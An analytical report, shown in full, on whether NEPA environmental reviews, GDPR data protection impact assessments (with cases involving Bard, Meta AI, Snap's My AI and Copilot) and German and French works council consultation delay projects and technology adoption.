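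The GAO's 2014 report found that information on NEPA's benefits was largely qualitative and that cost data were also scarce. The Department of Energy, an exception, recorded a median contractor cost of about $1.4 million per impact statement between 2003 and 2012, a small fraction of the cost of a large power plant. Avoided harms, such as damage to a wetland that a road misses, have no market price and no obvious comparison, so a cost-benefit study that includes only what agencies measure will make NEPA look worse than it is, by an unknown amount.

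### Did the 2023 time limits work?

The Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023 gave agencies one year to finish an environmental assessment and two years to finish an environmental impact statement. It also limited assessments to 75 pages and impact statements to 150, or 300 for unusually complex proposals. An agency may extend a deadline in consultation with the developer.

The median statement took less time in 2024 than in any of the previous five years, but the law can't have caused much of the improvement. Most of it came between 2019 and 2021, and a typical statement completed in 2024 began more than two years earlier, before the law existed.

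The official count of missed deadlines is also of little use. The Council on Environmental Quality (2025) told Congress that agencies had missed 153 deadlines for assessments and only two for impact statements between June 2023 and June 2025. Almost no impact statement could have been late, because one begun on the day the law took effect would not have reached its two-year limit until the last day of that period. The Army Corps of Engineers, which handles permits for building in rivers and wetlands, accounted for 85 of the 153 late assessments. The agencies did not report how many assessments they completed on time, so the share that were late cannot be calculated.

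Page limits had a clearer but modest effect. Zapatka and Landau found that the median length of energy impact statements fell from 260 pages to 212 after the law passed, though 35% still exceeded even the 300-page limit. Assessments did not get shorter, and most were already within their limit. The limits do not apply to appendices, which the study did not measure, so some of the material cut from the statements may have moved there.

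There is equally little evidence about earlier attempts to speed up reviews. Transportation Today describes a GAO report on more than 30 provisions that Congress had passed since 2005 to speed up highway and transit projects. The auditors could not tell whether the provisions had worked because agencies had not tracked review times well enough.

### Work before the clock starts

A time limit is easier to meet if much of the work happens before the clock starts. Under the 2023 law, the clock for a statement starts at the earliest of three events: the agency decides that the project needs a statement, tells the developer that its right-of-way application is complete, or issues a notice of intent. The agency controls all three. It can ask for more surveys before it accepts an application, which makes the official review look shorter even though the developer waits just as long.

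CEQ's figures begin at the notice of intent, so such a shift wouldn't appear in them. Records from three offshore wind farms give some idea of how large it could be.

| Project | Plan filed to notice | Notice to final statement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vineyard Wind 1 (plan filed 2017) | 3 months | 36 months | 39 months |
| Revolution Wind (2020) | 13 months | 27 months | 40 months |
| Empire Wind (2020) | 17 months | 27 months | 44 months |

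The two later reviews were nine months faster by the official measure, but no faster when measured from the day the developer filed its plan. Three projects are too few to prove much, and part of the wait before the later notices was probably due to the government's unfinished work on the wider study for Vineyard Wind. All three reviews began before the 2023 deadlines. But if agencies respond to those deadlines by accepting applications later, the published median will fall while developers wait just as long. Reporting the time from first application to decision would reveal this.

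### Seven County and the accelerated procedures

Agencies write long statements partly to protect themselves in court, so a change in what courts demand could matter more than a deadline. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry oil out of Utah. The government's impact statement ran to more than 3,600 pages, but an appeals court threw out the approval because the statement did not fully examine the effects of the extra oil drilling and refining. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that agencies need not study the effects of separate projects. It also told judges to give agencies "substantial deference" on what a review covers and how thoroughly.

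The ruling gives agencies reason to write shorter statements, and CEQ told them to revise their procedures accordingly. The ruling came more than three years after regulators approved the railway. No data yet exist on whether it has made reviews faster.

The government also shortened some reviews directly. In April 2025, the Interior Department introduced emergency procedures that allow 14 days for an assessment and about 28 for a full statement. They cover oil, gas, coal, uranium, critical minerals and geothermal energy, but not wind or solar. The department finished its review of one Utah uranium mine in 11 days. Another 2025 change, described in the National Law Review, lets developers pay a fee based on the review's expected cost to get a shorter deadline of six months for an assessment or one year for a statement.

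An 11-day review shows that an agency can complete the paperwork quickly, at least for a mine on a previously mined site. It does not show whether the agency would have noticed a serious problem. Experience with drug deadlines gives some reason to doubt that it would, though an agency can draw on earlier studies of an old site.

BAAJA, which President Trump signed on 3 December 2026, goes further by limiting legal challenges to reviews. Opponents now have 150 days to sue instead of up to six years, and they must have raised the issue during the public comment period. If a court finds a review flawed, the court must send it back for correction while the project continues.

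Bookbinder thinks the shorter time limit matters little, since opponents who took part in the review can usually decide within 150 days whether to sue. He is much more worried about the limit on what courts may do. If a bad review can no longer stop a project, he argues, agencies have a strong incentive to put in minimal effort. He concedes that judges had already grown reluctant to cancel permits, because an agency that repeats its review usually reaches the same decision.

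If agencies nearly always approve projects in the end, cancelling a permit mostly causes delay. But the high approval rate also fits the case for the law, because agencies may approve most projects only after the threat of a lawsuit has made them fix the worst problems. Agencies' 71% win rate in energy cases is consistent with both explanations, since courts could still cancel permits when those cases were decided.

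The October draft of the law also penalized officials personally. According to Bookbinder, if an agency missed a deadline, its senior career staff would have to spend at least half of each week fixing the failure, and its head could not travel more than 25 miles on official business. He doubts that these penalties are constitutional.

Faster reviews do not protect a developer from a change of government. In August 2025 the Interior Department ordered work to stop on Revolution Wind, which was about 80% complete and had already passed its environmental review. A court allowed construction to resume a month later. *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill* (Geman, 2026) reports that BAAJA makes permits harder to revoke, which renewable energy companies and Democrats wanted. Many environmental advocates and several tribal groups still opposed the bill.

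### Studying the area before the project

Agencies can also save time by studying a whole region once and then reviewing each project there more briefly. NEPA already allows this, but only 12% of the assessments and statements for low-carbon energy in Zapatka and Landau's data used this approach. A standard full statement took a median of 1,087 days, compared with 734 for an assessment that built on an earlier regional review. The regional review itself took 914 days, so saving 353 days per project would make up for that time by the third project. This calculation relies on small samples and assumes that each project would otherwise have needed a full statement and that the shorter assessment would be enough.

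Germany applied this idea to onshore wind on a much larger scale. A 2022 law requires the states to set aside 2% of the country's land for wind power by the end of 2032. Lawmakers also declared renewable energy to be in the overriding public interest, which gives it more weight against other concerns in permit decisions. They settled many local disputes about birds by adopting a national list of 15 species at risk from turbines and standard distances from their nests.

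In 2023 Germany further reduced environmental review for wind projects, using an EU emergency regulation. Developers no longer needed a separate environmental impact assessment or a full species study for each project if a state had already assessed the environmental effects of the wind area. Officials used existing data to order protective measures, such as switching turbines off at certain times. If the data were inadequate, the developer paid into a species protection fund.

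Approvals of new wind capacity rose from about 4 gigawatts in 2022 to about 14 gigawatts in 2024. The reforms probably caused much of the increase, because it followed them closely and developers had complained about the steps they changed. But the government also raised the maximum price for wind power in its auctions by 25% for 2023, which would have brought in more applications even under the old rules. The approval totals alone therefore don't show how much of the increase came from faster decisions and how much from more applications.

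Developers installed about 3.3 gigawatts of wind capacity in 2024, less than a quarter of what officials approved that year. Some lag is normal because a wind farm takes a year or two to build after it gets a permit. Developers also have to win an auction, obtain turbines and transformers, secure a grid connection and get permission to transport very large blades by road. The effect on birds will take longer to measure, and skipping the species studies leaves researchers with fewer local surveys for comparison.

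## Have data protection impact assessments delayed digital products?

Under European data protection law, unlike under NEPA, the organisation that wants to go ahead does the assessment itself, and usually nobody has to approve it. Delays therefore come mainly from writing the assessment or from a regulator stepping in.

### When organisations must assess themselves

Since May 2018, Article 35 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, to complete a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before high-risk processing. The UK kept nearly the same text after leaving the EU.

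Rijo (2026) explains in *DPIA* that the GDPR replaced a system in which organisations notified regulators of most data processing and regulators checked the risky kinds in advance. Europe thus moved towards self-assessment two years after US chemicals law had moved towards checks by regulators.

Three kinds of processing always need a DPIA:

- extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to legal or similarly serious decisions about them
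- large-scale use of sensitive data, such as health, biometric or criminal records
- large-scale, systematic monitoring of public places.

For all other processing, the controller judges how risky it is. European regulators have published nine criteria for this, including innovative technology, large scale, and data about vulnerable people such as children and employees. Processing that meets two of them will usually need a DPIA. For example, a new chatbot for teenagers would meet at least two.

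In a DPIA, the controller must describe the processing and its purpose, judge whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to individuals, and set out the safeguards. The law prescribes no format. Controllers who skip a required DPIA risk a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

If a high risk remains after the safeguards, the controller must consult the regulator before starting. The regulator has eight weeks to give written advice and can take six more for complex cases, up to 14 weeks in total. Read literally, Article 36 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the GDPR's formal title, requires consultation whenever the risk would be high without safeguards, which would cover almost every DPIA. Regulators require it only when the risk is still high with safeguards in place.

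Under this reading, much depends on the controller's own scoring. Organisations commonly multiply the likelihood of a harm by its severity. Suppose a company scores each from 1 to 4 and treats 8 or more as high. A data leak with a likelihood of 2 and a severity of 4 scores 8. If the company decides that encryption reduces the likelihood to 1, the score falls to 4 and it can launch without consulting anyone.

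A company that keeps its risk score at 8 has to wait and also draws the regulator's attention to its weakest point. Formal consultations are probably rare for this reason.

Even a consultation does not end in approval. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), which supervises many large technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland, explains in *Prior Consultation* that it replies when a plan appears to break the law or the controller has not dealt with the risks properly. A controller that hears nothing may go ahead, but it remains liable if the processing is unlawful. The DPC can also use its ordinary powers, which include banning the processing.

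### Google's Bard: a delay of about a month

In May 2023 Google announced a "worldwide" launch of its chatbot Bard that left out the EU, as Neowin's *Google Bard's EU launch gets delayed due to privacy issues* notes. Google then told the DPC that it would launch there in mid-June. The DPC's deputy commissioner, Graham Doyle, said the regulator had received no detailed briefing, DPIA or supporting documents, according to Silicon Republic. Google postponed the launch.

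The GDPR doesn't require a company to send its DPIA to the regulator unless it is consulting the regulator about a remaining high risk. The DPC's complaint therefore doesn't show that Google had failed to write one. But the regulator can demand documents and punish violations later, so launching over its public objection would have been risky.

Google launched Bard in the EU on 13 July, about a month later than planned. Akin's *Google announced it would roll out its AI chatbot, Bard* (2023) reports that Google had made its use of data more transparent and let users opt out of some uses.

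In the UK, unlike in the EU, Bard launched before the data protection regulator asked for a DPIA. Google opened it to British users in March, and in June the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2023) wrote to ask the company for any DPIAs on Bard or the model behind it, PaLM 2. The letter came two days after the news of the delay in Ireland. British users had the chatbot almost four months before people in the EU did, and the regulator had not seen a DPIA during that time.

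In 2024 the DPC opened an inquiry into whether PaLM 2 complied with the GDPR. GZERO Media's *Ireland sniffs around Google's AI models* notes that Google had largely replaced PaLM 2 with its Gemini models by then. Such an inquiry can still lead to a penalty or set a precedent, but it comes too late to protect most users.

### Meta AI: a longer delay with several causes

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, released its AI features in the United States in 2023. In March 2024 it told the DPC that it planned to train its models on public posts by adults in the EU. Privacy Laws & Business' *Ireland, Hamburg DPAs take action on Meta's AI training model* reports that Meta would use photos, captions and posts unless people objected by 26 June. Meta paused the plan on 14 June after intensive discussions with the DPC and pressure from Hamburg's regulator. It called this a "step backwards for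 European innovation".

Meta began training its AI on 27 May 2025, eleven months after the deadline for objections. In that time it had rewritten its notices to users, made the objection form easier to use and given people longer to respond, according to RTÉ. The DPC also required a report from Meta, due in October 2025, on how well the safeguards were working. Some of the delay came from the regulators, because the DPC asked the European Data Protection Board for a common view on AI training and did not receive it until December 2024.

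Meta held back its AI assistant in Europe in June 2024, saying it would be second-rate without local data. The assistant came to smart glasses in France, Italy, Ireland and Spain that November, and to Meta's apps in 41 European countries in March 2025. European users could not generate or edit images at first, according to Thurrott's *Meta AI is Coming to the EU With Some Limitations*.

The version Meta launched had not been trained on EU users' data, a company manager confirmed in Maginative's *Meta's AI Assistant Expands to 41 European Countries with Limited Capabilities*. So the dispute over training did not stop Meta from offering an assistant in Europe, and at least part of the nine-month wait was a business decision. Meta blamed Europe's "complex regulatory system", which covers far more than DPIAs. The DPC was mostly concerned with Meta's duties to inform users and let them object,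 which would exist without Article 35.

Even after eleven months, the DPC had not approved Meta's training, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025*. The DPC also said it had not approved LinkedIn's training, but that the company's new safeguards had sufficiently addressed its concerns and it would keep monitoring. A drug company that passes FDA review can sell its product with an approval, but a company that completes long discussions with a data protection regulator can still be investigated over the same processing.

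### Snap's My AI: no delay, and a late assessment

Snap launched My AI, a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology, for Snapchat's paying subscribers on 27 February 2023 and for all users on 19 April. Snapchat had 21 million monthly users in the UK, many of them teenagers. The ICO opened an investigation in June and issued a preliminary enforcement notice on 6 October (ICO, *Other decisions*, 2024).

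The regulator provisionally found that Snap's assessment before launch had not properly considered the risks of generative AI, especially to users aged 13 to 17. If the notice had become final, Snap could have had to withdraw the chatbot from UK users until it completed an adequate assessment, according to Decision Marketing's *ICO steps up GenAI warning despite Snapchat let off*.

Snap completed a revised DPIA on 22 November. *Snap My AI*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, compares the versions. The new one considered how generative AI differed from Snap's earlier technology and how much more sensitive data it might collect. It also examined the risks to teenagers in more detail and explained how far each safeguard would reduce them. The ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) found no violation of Article 35 or 36 as of 22 November and closed the case.

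Snap's chatbot, My AI, was available for almost nine months before Snap had an assessment that satisfied the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). The main documented change was to the paperwork, although the ICO also said Snap had shown it had suitable safeguards. The ICO's decision did not consider whether the chatbot complied with the rest of data protection law.

The case shows how much depends on the controller's own judgement. Snap's early DPIAs stated that the processing posed an unmitigated high risk to children. Taken at face value, this meant Snap should have consulted the ICO before launch, and the preliminary notice accused it of failing to do so. Snap replied that the statement was a mistake and that it had never believed the risk was that high. The ICO accepted this evidence and dropped the allegation.

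| Product | What the regulator wanted | Delay | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bard (EU) | A briefing, a DPIA and supporting documents | About one month | Clearer information and more control for users |
| Meta's AI training (EU) | Better notice and a real chance to object | Eleven months | New notices, easier objection forms, a follow-up report |
| Meta's assistant (EU) | No separate demand on record | About nine months, partly Meta's choice | Launched without EU training data or image tools |
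| My AI (UK) | An adequate risk assessment, above all for teenagers | None | A fuller DPIA |

These cases became public because a regulator objected, so they are weak evidence about the thousands of products whose DPIAs caused no dispute. They suggest that writing the assessment takes little time compared with arguing about whether the processing is lawful. Where the regulator acted before launch, users waited, but the product launched with the improvements in place. Snap's users got the product immediately, before a proper assessment had been done.

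### When the customer does the assessment

A company or government that buys office software is usually the controller for its own employees' data, so it must assess a product that it did not design and whose workings it can't easily see. The Dutch government used this duty to gain bargaining power.

In 2018 the Dutch justice ministry commissioned a DPIA of Microsoft Office from Privacy Company, a consultancy. The researchers found that Microsoft was collecting 23,000 to 25,000 types of event data on how people used programs such as Word and Outlook, with little documentation and no way to switch it off. They identified eight high risks. The government had about 300,000 workstations, so Microsoft had good reason to negotiate. By the middle of 2019, new contract terms and settings had removed those risks from the desktop version, though not from all the web and mobile versions. In November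 2019 Microsoft offered similar terms to its business and public-sector customers worldwide.

Google went through a similar process with its Workspace office software. An assessment still found eight high risks in early 2021, and the Dutch data protection regulator advised schools to stop using the software before the next school year unless Google resolved them. That summer, Google agreed to new terms that restricted its use of data about customers' activity.

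Neither product was new, so these reviews did not hold up a launch. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, was a better test of delay. In December 2024 SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities and colleges, identified four high risks in a DPIA and advised its members not to use the assistant. Its concerns included inaccurate personal information in Copilot's answers and poor explanations of what data Microsoft kept. After Microsoft made changes, SURF lowered its rating to medium in September 2025 and advised caution instead. For institutions that followed the original advice, the review delayed adoption by at least nine months.

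The Dutch cases are the best evidence that DPIAs can improve products. The assessors worked for the customer, which had no reason to play down the risks and could threaten to stop buying. Microsoft's worldwide change also gave smaller customers better terms without paying for an investigation. But few buyers have a ministry's budget or hundreds of thousands of workstations. A single school with the same findings would probably have had to accept the standard contract or do without the software.

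### How good are completed DPIAs?

The GDPR does not require organisations to publish their DPIAs, so outsiders mostly see those that end in an investigation. Some of these are poor. Snap produced four versions of a DPIA during 2023, and Anthony Collins' *Investigation into chatbot a warning shot for industry* describes the risk assessment in them as a cursory table. FC Barcelona rated 14 of the 17 risks in one DPIA as low, and still received a fine under Article 35.

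Regulators investigate the worst cases first, so the average DPIA may be much better than these two. The weakness they share arises because a controller's own staff carry out the assessment, often after the company has set a launch date, and a low risk score lets the launch go ahead. The GDPR requires the controller to ask its data protection officer for advice if it has one, seek the views of the people affected "where appropriate", and review the assessment when the risk changes, but neither the officer nor the people affected can veto the result.

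To make assessments more consistent, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, announced a voluntary template in *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026). Its predefined fields prompt complete answers and can help companies remember to consider children or sensitive data. But the template can't make companies answer honestly or explain why a safeguard will work, an explanation that was missing from Snap's table.

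### What the studies of the GDPR measure

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps on the Google Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps left the store after the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half. Using a model of which apps developers launch and which ones people use, the paper estimates that the law reduces app use and the value consumers get from apps by about a third in the long run.

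The fall in new apps is large and closely follows the start of the law, so the GDPR probably caused much of it. The size of the effect is less certain, because almost any app on the Play Store can reach European users, which leaves no clean group of unaffected apps for comparison, and because Google changed its own rules for developers in the same period. The estimate of lost value also counts the enjoyment people would have had from the missing apps but not what they gained in privacy. Studies that count only months of drug delay similarly leave out the benefits of review.

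Other studies found smaller or temporary effects. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found in *Privacy and Market Concentration* that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers a week after the GDPR took effect. The websites mostly dropped small suppliers, which left Google and Facebook with a larger share. The overall decline had disappeared by the end of 2018, although it lasted longer in advertising, which regulators watched most closely.

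None of these results measures the effect of DPIAs alone. The DPIA duty took effect on the same day in May 2018 as stricter rules on consent, new rights for users and much larger fines, so a study that compares apps before and after that day measures their combined effect. DPIAs probably did not cause most of the loss of apps. A small developer with a simple game would rarely need a DPIA, but would still have to rewrite its privacy notice, handle requests to delete data and worry about fines.

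A better test would use differences between countries. Each national regulator publishes its own list of processing that needs a DPIA, and in 2018 the European Data Protection Board issued 22 opinions on draft lists, requesting additions to some and deletions from others. Researchers could compare products whose processing appears on one country's list but not on a neighbour's. The comparison would be imperfect, because high-risk processing needs a DPIA whether or not it is on a list and many companies follow a single policy across Europe.

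### The proposals to simplify the duty

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. The Commission estimated that the package would save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). A companion law postponing the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems has already passed.

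For DPIAs, the main change would be a single EU list of processing that needs an assessment, replacing the national lists. A second EU list would cover processing that doesn't need one. National regulators can currently choose whether to publish lists of this kind. A June draft by the Council of the EU (2026), which represents the member states' governments, kept both lists, along with a common template and method. It would require a review of them at least every three years. According to Matheson's *EDPB adopts common DPIA template*, the template, which is now voluntary, could become mandatory as a result.

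The trigger would still be a high risk to people's rights, so how far the duty narrows depends mostly on what the exempt list contains, which nobody has settled yet. A company selling in several countries would benefit from one list to check. But a list that regulators revise only every few years could miss new kinds of product. A list written before 2022, for example, would probably not have named generative chatbots.

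The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White explains in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that talks on the final text can begin only once the European Parliament has agreed its own position. If the single list becomes law, researchers will no longer be able to use differences between countries. But the change would subject some products to the duty and exempt others on a known date, and comparing the two groups could give the first direct estimate of how much a DPIA delays a launch.

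## Does worker consultation slow the adoption of workplace technology?

People whose data a DPIA covers cannot veto its result. In Germany, employees can get a veto through a works council, which must agree before an employer uses technology that can monitor staff. French employers must also consult their works councils, but the councils can only delay a project by a month or two. Economists have studied Germany far more closely, and have found small or no differences in technology adoption between firms with and without works councils, but clearer differences in what happens to workers.

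### Agreement before use in Germany

Employees in any German workplace with at least five permanent staff may elect a works council, but nobody has to set one up. In 2016 only 9% of eligible workplaces had one. Most large workplaces have one, so councils still represent about 40% of workers.

The most important rule for technology is Section 87(1) No. 6 of the Works Constitution Act, which covers technical systems intended to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. In practice the rule is broader. Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), a law firm's guide for employers, applies it to any AI system capable of monitoring. Much office software records who did what and when, so the rule can cover tools bought for purposes other than surveillance.

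The process has four main steps.

1. The employer tells the council about the system while still planning it, and consults on how it will affect employees.
2. The two sides negotiate. The council can bring in an expert at the employer's expense if it needs one.
3. If they cannot agree, a conciliation board decides whether the employer may use the system and on what conditions.
4. The employer waits for the agreement or the ruling. An employer who starts early risks an injunction, and a court may decide that staff did not have to follow instructions based on the system.

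The law sets no fixed time limit for the negotiations. Older systems can also be challenged, because a newly elected council can claim its rights over technology that the employer installed before the council existed.

Other rights depend on what a tool does. For example, an employer needs the council's agreement on the selection criteria if AI helps choose whom to make redundant, but a general assistant that drafts and summarises text would not normally trigger that right.

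Orrick's briefing *German Government Reform Package* (2026) describes the monitoring rule as a frequent source of administrative work that can delay digital projects. Covington warns of substantial delays when a dispute reaches the conciliation board. Both law firms advise employers, and neither gives a figure for the delay.

### A limit of one or two months in France

French companies with at least 50 employees must consult their works council, the *comité social et économique*, before introducing new technology, and can't start until the consultation ends. But the council only gives an opinion, so the employer may go ahead over its objections. According to an article on Mondaq, a legal news site, consultation can delay an AI project by one month, or two if the council uses an expert. A French company can therefore plan for the delay, while a German company can't do so with any confidence.

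French companies have mostly run into trouble by starting before they consulted their works councils. Semaine sociale Lamy (2025), a French legal journal, describes a company that presented its works council with a plan for several new AI applications in January 2024, then began testing them without a consultation. The council asked for one several times, but management opened it only after the council sued.

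On 14 February 2025 a court in Nanterre suspended the tools. The company was still piloting them, but staff had been using some for several months. According to *Intelligence artificielle*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, the court considered this a first rollout rather than a preliminary experiment. Ogletree Deakins, another law firm, reports that the company also had to pay a fine. The suspension came 13 months after the company presented its plan, whereas a consultation at the start would have taken two months at most.

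The right moment to consult is hard to choose. Before a pilot, the council has little evidence about how the tool will change people's work. After a long pilot, staff may already depend on it and the company has less reason to listen. The Nanterre ruling seems to leave room for a very short test before consultation, but does not specify a maximum length.

In July 2025 a court in Créteil suspended AI tools that a trade press company had given its staff to help draft articles. L&E Global's *France* (2025) describes this as the first French ruling to state explicitly that employers must consult before deploying AI. The Paris Court of Appeal ordered a similar suspension in May 2026, probably in the same case. Flichy Grangé's *Consultation with the Workers' Council before introducing AI technologies into the company* (2026) explains that the court considers a technology new if it is new to the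 company, however common it is elsewhere. Some staff had already used AI tools on their own initiative, but the court did not accept this as a reason to skip consultation.

CMS's *Copilot 365 n’est pas un projet important* reports that a Paris court decided in February 2026 that introducing Microsoft's Copilot 365 was not a big enough change to require consultation. CMS's *Déploiement de l’IA* finds that judges tend to side with works councils on whether a consultation must happen, but less consistently on whether the council may appoint an expert. Appointing an expert extends the employer's wait from one month to two.

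### Do firms with councils have less technology?

*Do German Works Councils Counter or Foster the Implementation of Digital Technologies?* (Genz, Bellmann and Matthes, 2018) used a 2016 employer survey to compare 9,841 private German workplaces with at least five employees. Managers rated, from 1 to 10, how well equipped their workplace was with digital technologies compared with others in its industry.

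In the raw data, workplaces with councils look better equipped. About 55% rated themselves 7 or higher, compared with 42% of those without councils.

Size explains much of this. In the sample, 87% of workplaces with more than 500 employees had a council, but only 20% of those with fewer than 200 did, and large firms also tend to buy more technology. Suppose there are 100 large firms, 90 of them with councils, and 400 small firms, 80 of them with councils. Large firms score 7 without a council, small firms score 5, and a council lowers either score by 0.3. The firms with councils then average about 5.8 and the others about 5.1, so councils appear to raise the score by 0.7 even though they lower it in every firm that has one.

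Genz and colleagues therefore adjusted for size, industry, age, profits, competition and the make-up of the workforce. They limited this analysis to the 3,529 workplaces that gave complete answers and saw some use for digital technologies. As a further check, they reweighted the workplaces without councils to resemble those with councils on all these traits.

| Workplaces compared | Score with a council, relative to no council |
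|---|---|
| All with 5 or more employees | 0.31 lower |
| 5 to 199 employees | 0.32 lower |
| 200 to 500 employees | 0.40 lower (borderline significant) |
| More than 500 employees | No difference, but only 173 workplaces |
| All, after reweighting | 0.30 lower |

Councils also have a duty to protect health and safety, so they might welcome machines that take over heavy lifting. The data offer some support for this. Where no employee did physically demanding work, workplaces with councils scored 5.9 and those without scored 6.3. Where every employee did, workplaces with councils scored 5.7 and those without scored 5.6. On these estimates, workplaces with councils score lower until about 85% of the staff do strenuous work. However, only 46 workplaces were at the high end of this range, and after reweighting the pattern was too weak to distinguish from chance. The result was stronger for how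 seriously managers had considered digital technologies than for what they had installed.

A gap of 0.3 on a ten-point scale is small, and it is based on managers' opinions. Managers frustrated by slow negotiations may judge their equipment more harshly. The survey covers only one year, so it can't show whether councils led firms to buy less. Workers sometimes elect a council because they have heard that management plans to automate, which would instead raise the ratings of workplaces with councils. Leaving out recently founded workplaces and councils did not change the pattern, but Genz and colleagues still decline to draw a causal conclusion.

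In its 2022 survey, the German Economic Institute, a research institute financed by German business, found that firms with and without worker representation had recently introduced about the same number of digital technologies (*Areas of Conflict and the Role of Works Councils*, 2024). An earlier analysis by the institute found works councils in just over 10% of the most digitalised companies and 9.7% of much less advanced ones. In 2018, more than 90% of managements either agreed with their council from the outset or negotiated a joint solution.

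The institute uses these results to argue against giving councils more rights, since councils don't seem to speed up digital change. But the results are equally strong evidence against employers' frequent claim that councils obstruct it. The two sets of findings also conflict less than they appear to. Counting recent purchases measures something different from asking managers how well equipped they are, and a survey can easily miss a difference as small as the one Genz and colleagues report.

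### What councils changed when robots arrived

Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025), in *Organized Labor Versus Robots?*, had better data on what happened after a firm adopted a technology. They identified German plants that installed industrial robots for the first time between 2015 and 2018. They matched each production worker in those plants with a similar worker in the same industry and type of job at a plant that never had robots. The two plants also had to either both have a council or both lack one. The final sample contained 17,721 workers in 718 plants.

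Comparing the matched workers over the next three years gives the effect of robots. The difference in that effect between plants with and without councils is an estimate of what the councils changed.

- **Keeping jobs.** In plants with councils, workers were about 4 percentage points more likely to stay after robots arrived than similar workers in plants without robots. Robots had no such effect in plants without councils.
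- **Older workers.** Without a council, workers aged 55 and over were about 3 points less likely to have any job three years later. Councils reduced most of this loss.
- **Wages.** Workers in routine manual jobs earned about 3.5% more than they would have without a council, because plants without councils cut their pay. Average wages did not differ.
- **Training.** Plants with councils trained a larger share of their staff. The gap was 5 points before the robots, 15 points while the plant was installing them, and 7 points afterwards.

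Councils protected existing workers most where employers could easily replace them. Where workers were scarce, firms kept their staff with or without a council. Plants with councils also hired fewer new people around the time the robots arrived, so some of the burden fell on outsiders. Total employment grew at about the same rate in plants with and without councils.

Before the robots were installed, plants with councils produced about 12% more value per worker than similar plants without councils, a gap that could be due to chance. Afterwards, the gap was about 30%. This comparison covers fewer than 200 plants and, according to the study, does not establish cause. Plants with councils may already have been better managed.

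Findeisen and colleagues conclude that councils do not hinder the adoption of robots, but their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence on jobs. About 1.6% of the 11,888 workplaces began using robots during the period. The rate was 0.4 percentage points lower in workplaces with a council, after adjusting for size and industry. That difference is not statistically significant, but the margin of error runs from about 1.2 points lower to 0.4 points higher, so councils could have cut new adoption by half or more. The estimated difference is closer to zero when workplaces that already had robots are included.

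The study's explanation for the productivity gap also implies that councils deter some projects. Because councils make it expensive to replace workers, firms would install robots only where the gains cover that expense, and would drop projects that displace many workers for a small gain. Plants with councils did not have more robots per worker, but a larger share of their robots were the big, fenced-off kind, which are usually more productive. If this explanation is right, somewhat lower adoption would cost the economy less than one would expect from the number of robots not installed.

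Evidence on robot adoption is also a limited guide to software adoption. The council's strongest right over technology concerns monitoring, and a robot behind a fence probably records much less about individual staff than an AI system that scores their calls.

### Wider evidence on codetermination

Older studies mostly examined whether firms with works councils invent more, and their results are mixed. One found that these firms made more small improvements to existing products. Another found a benefit only in firms that also had a collective agreement with a union. These results are weak evidence about adoption, because inventing a product is different from buying someone else's.

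Simon Jäger, Shakked Noy and Benjamin Schoefer surveyed the research on codetermination in 2022. Findeisen and colleagues quote them as saying that the effects of works councils "remain an open research question", because researchers lack cases in which firms had or lacked a council for reasons unrelated to their circumstances. Most studies therefore compare firms whose workers chose to elect a council with firms whose workers did not.

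Findeisen and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Jäger, Schoefer and Jörg Heining, which found that giving workers seats on company boards can increase investment in buildings and equipment. This is evidence that worker influence does not always reduce investment. But board members vote on a company's overall direction and don't negotiate over each new system, so the study does not test the monitoring rule.

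### AI in firms that have councils

The most recent evidence comes from the publicly funded Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin. *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace* (Krzywdzinski and Wotschack, 2026) reports on telephone interviews with managers at 385 German companies in 2024 and 440 in 2025. Half of the companies had some form of AI in routine use in 2024. A year later 62% did, and another 12% were running pilots.

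Every company in the survey had a works council, so the figures can't show whether councils slow adoption. They do show that AI use can grow quickly where employees have a legal right to negotiate over it, but it might have grown faster without that right. The rates also don't represent German business as a whole, because the institute left out companies with fewer than 50 employees and concentrated on industries likely to use AI. Part of the increase may come from the change in sample. Among the 160 companies interviewed in both years, AI use rose only from 45% to 49% in IT, but from 30% to 41% in research and development.

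In 2025, 53% of the works council members interviewed said they took part in introducing new technology, and 35% said they took part in planning it. About half reported little involvement at any stage, and Krzywdzinski and Wotschack write that these councils repeatedly have to fight even for rights that the law guarantees. When employers leave the council out, consultation neither delays the technology nor protects anyone, unless the council goes to court. This may be one reason why the differences between firms with and without councils are so small.

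The number of companies with an agreement specifically about AI rose from 4 to 31. Among the companies interviewed twice, it rose from 2 to 12, so the increase is not just a result of interviewing different companies. But those 31 are only about 13% of the 233 councils interviewed in 2025, so most companies use AI under a general agreement on IT systems or without any agreement. A general agreement could save time, much as a regional environmental review does, because the two sides settle the main rules once and then discuss only what is unusual about each new tool.

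Managers and councils often disagree over how long a pilot may last, what data a system may collect and whether the council may hire an expert. In 28% of cases they also disagreed over what counts as AI, up from 22% a year earlier. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack suggest that money may be part of the reason. Since 2021, councils have had a right to outside expertise on AI at the company's expense, which gives employers a reason to call a product ordinary software and councils a reason to call it AI.

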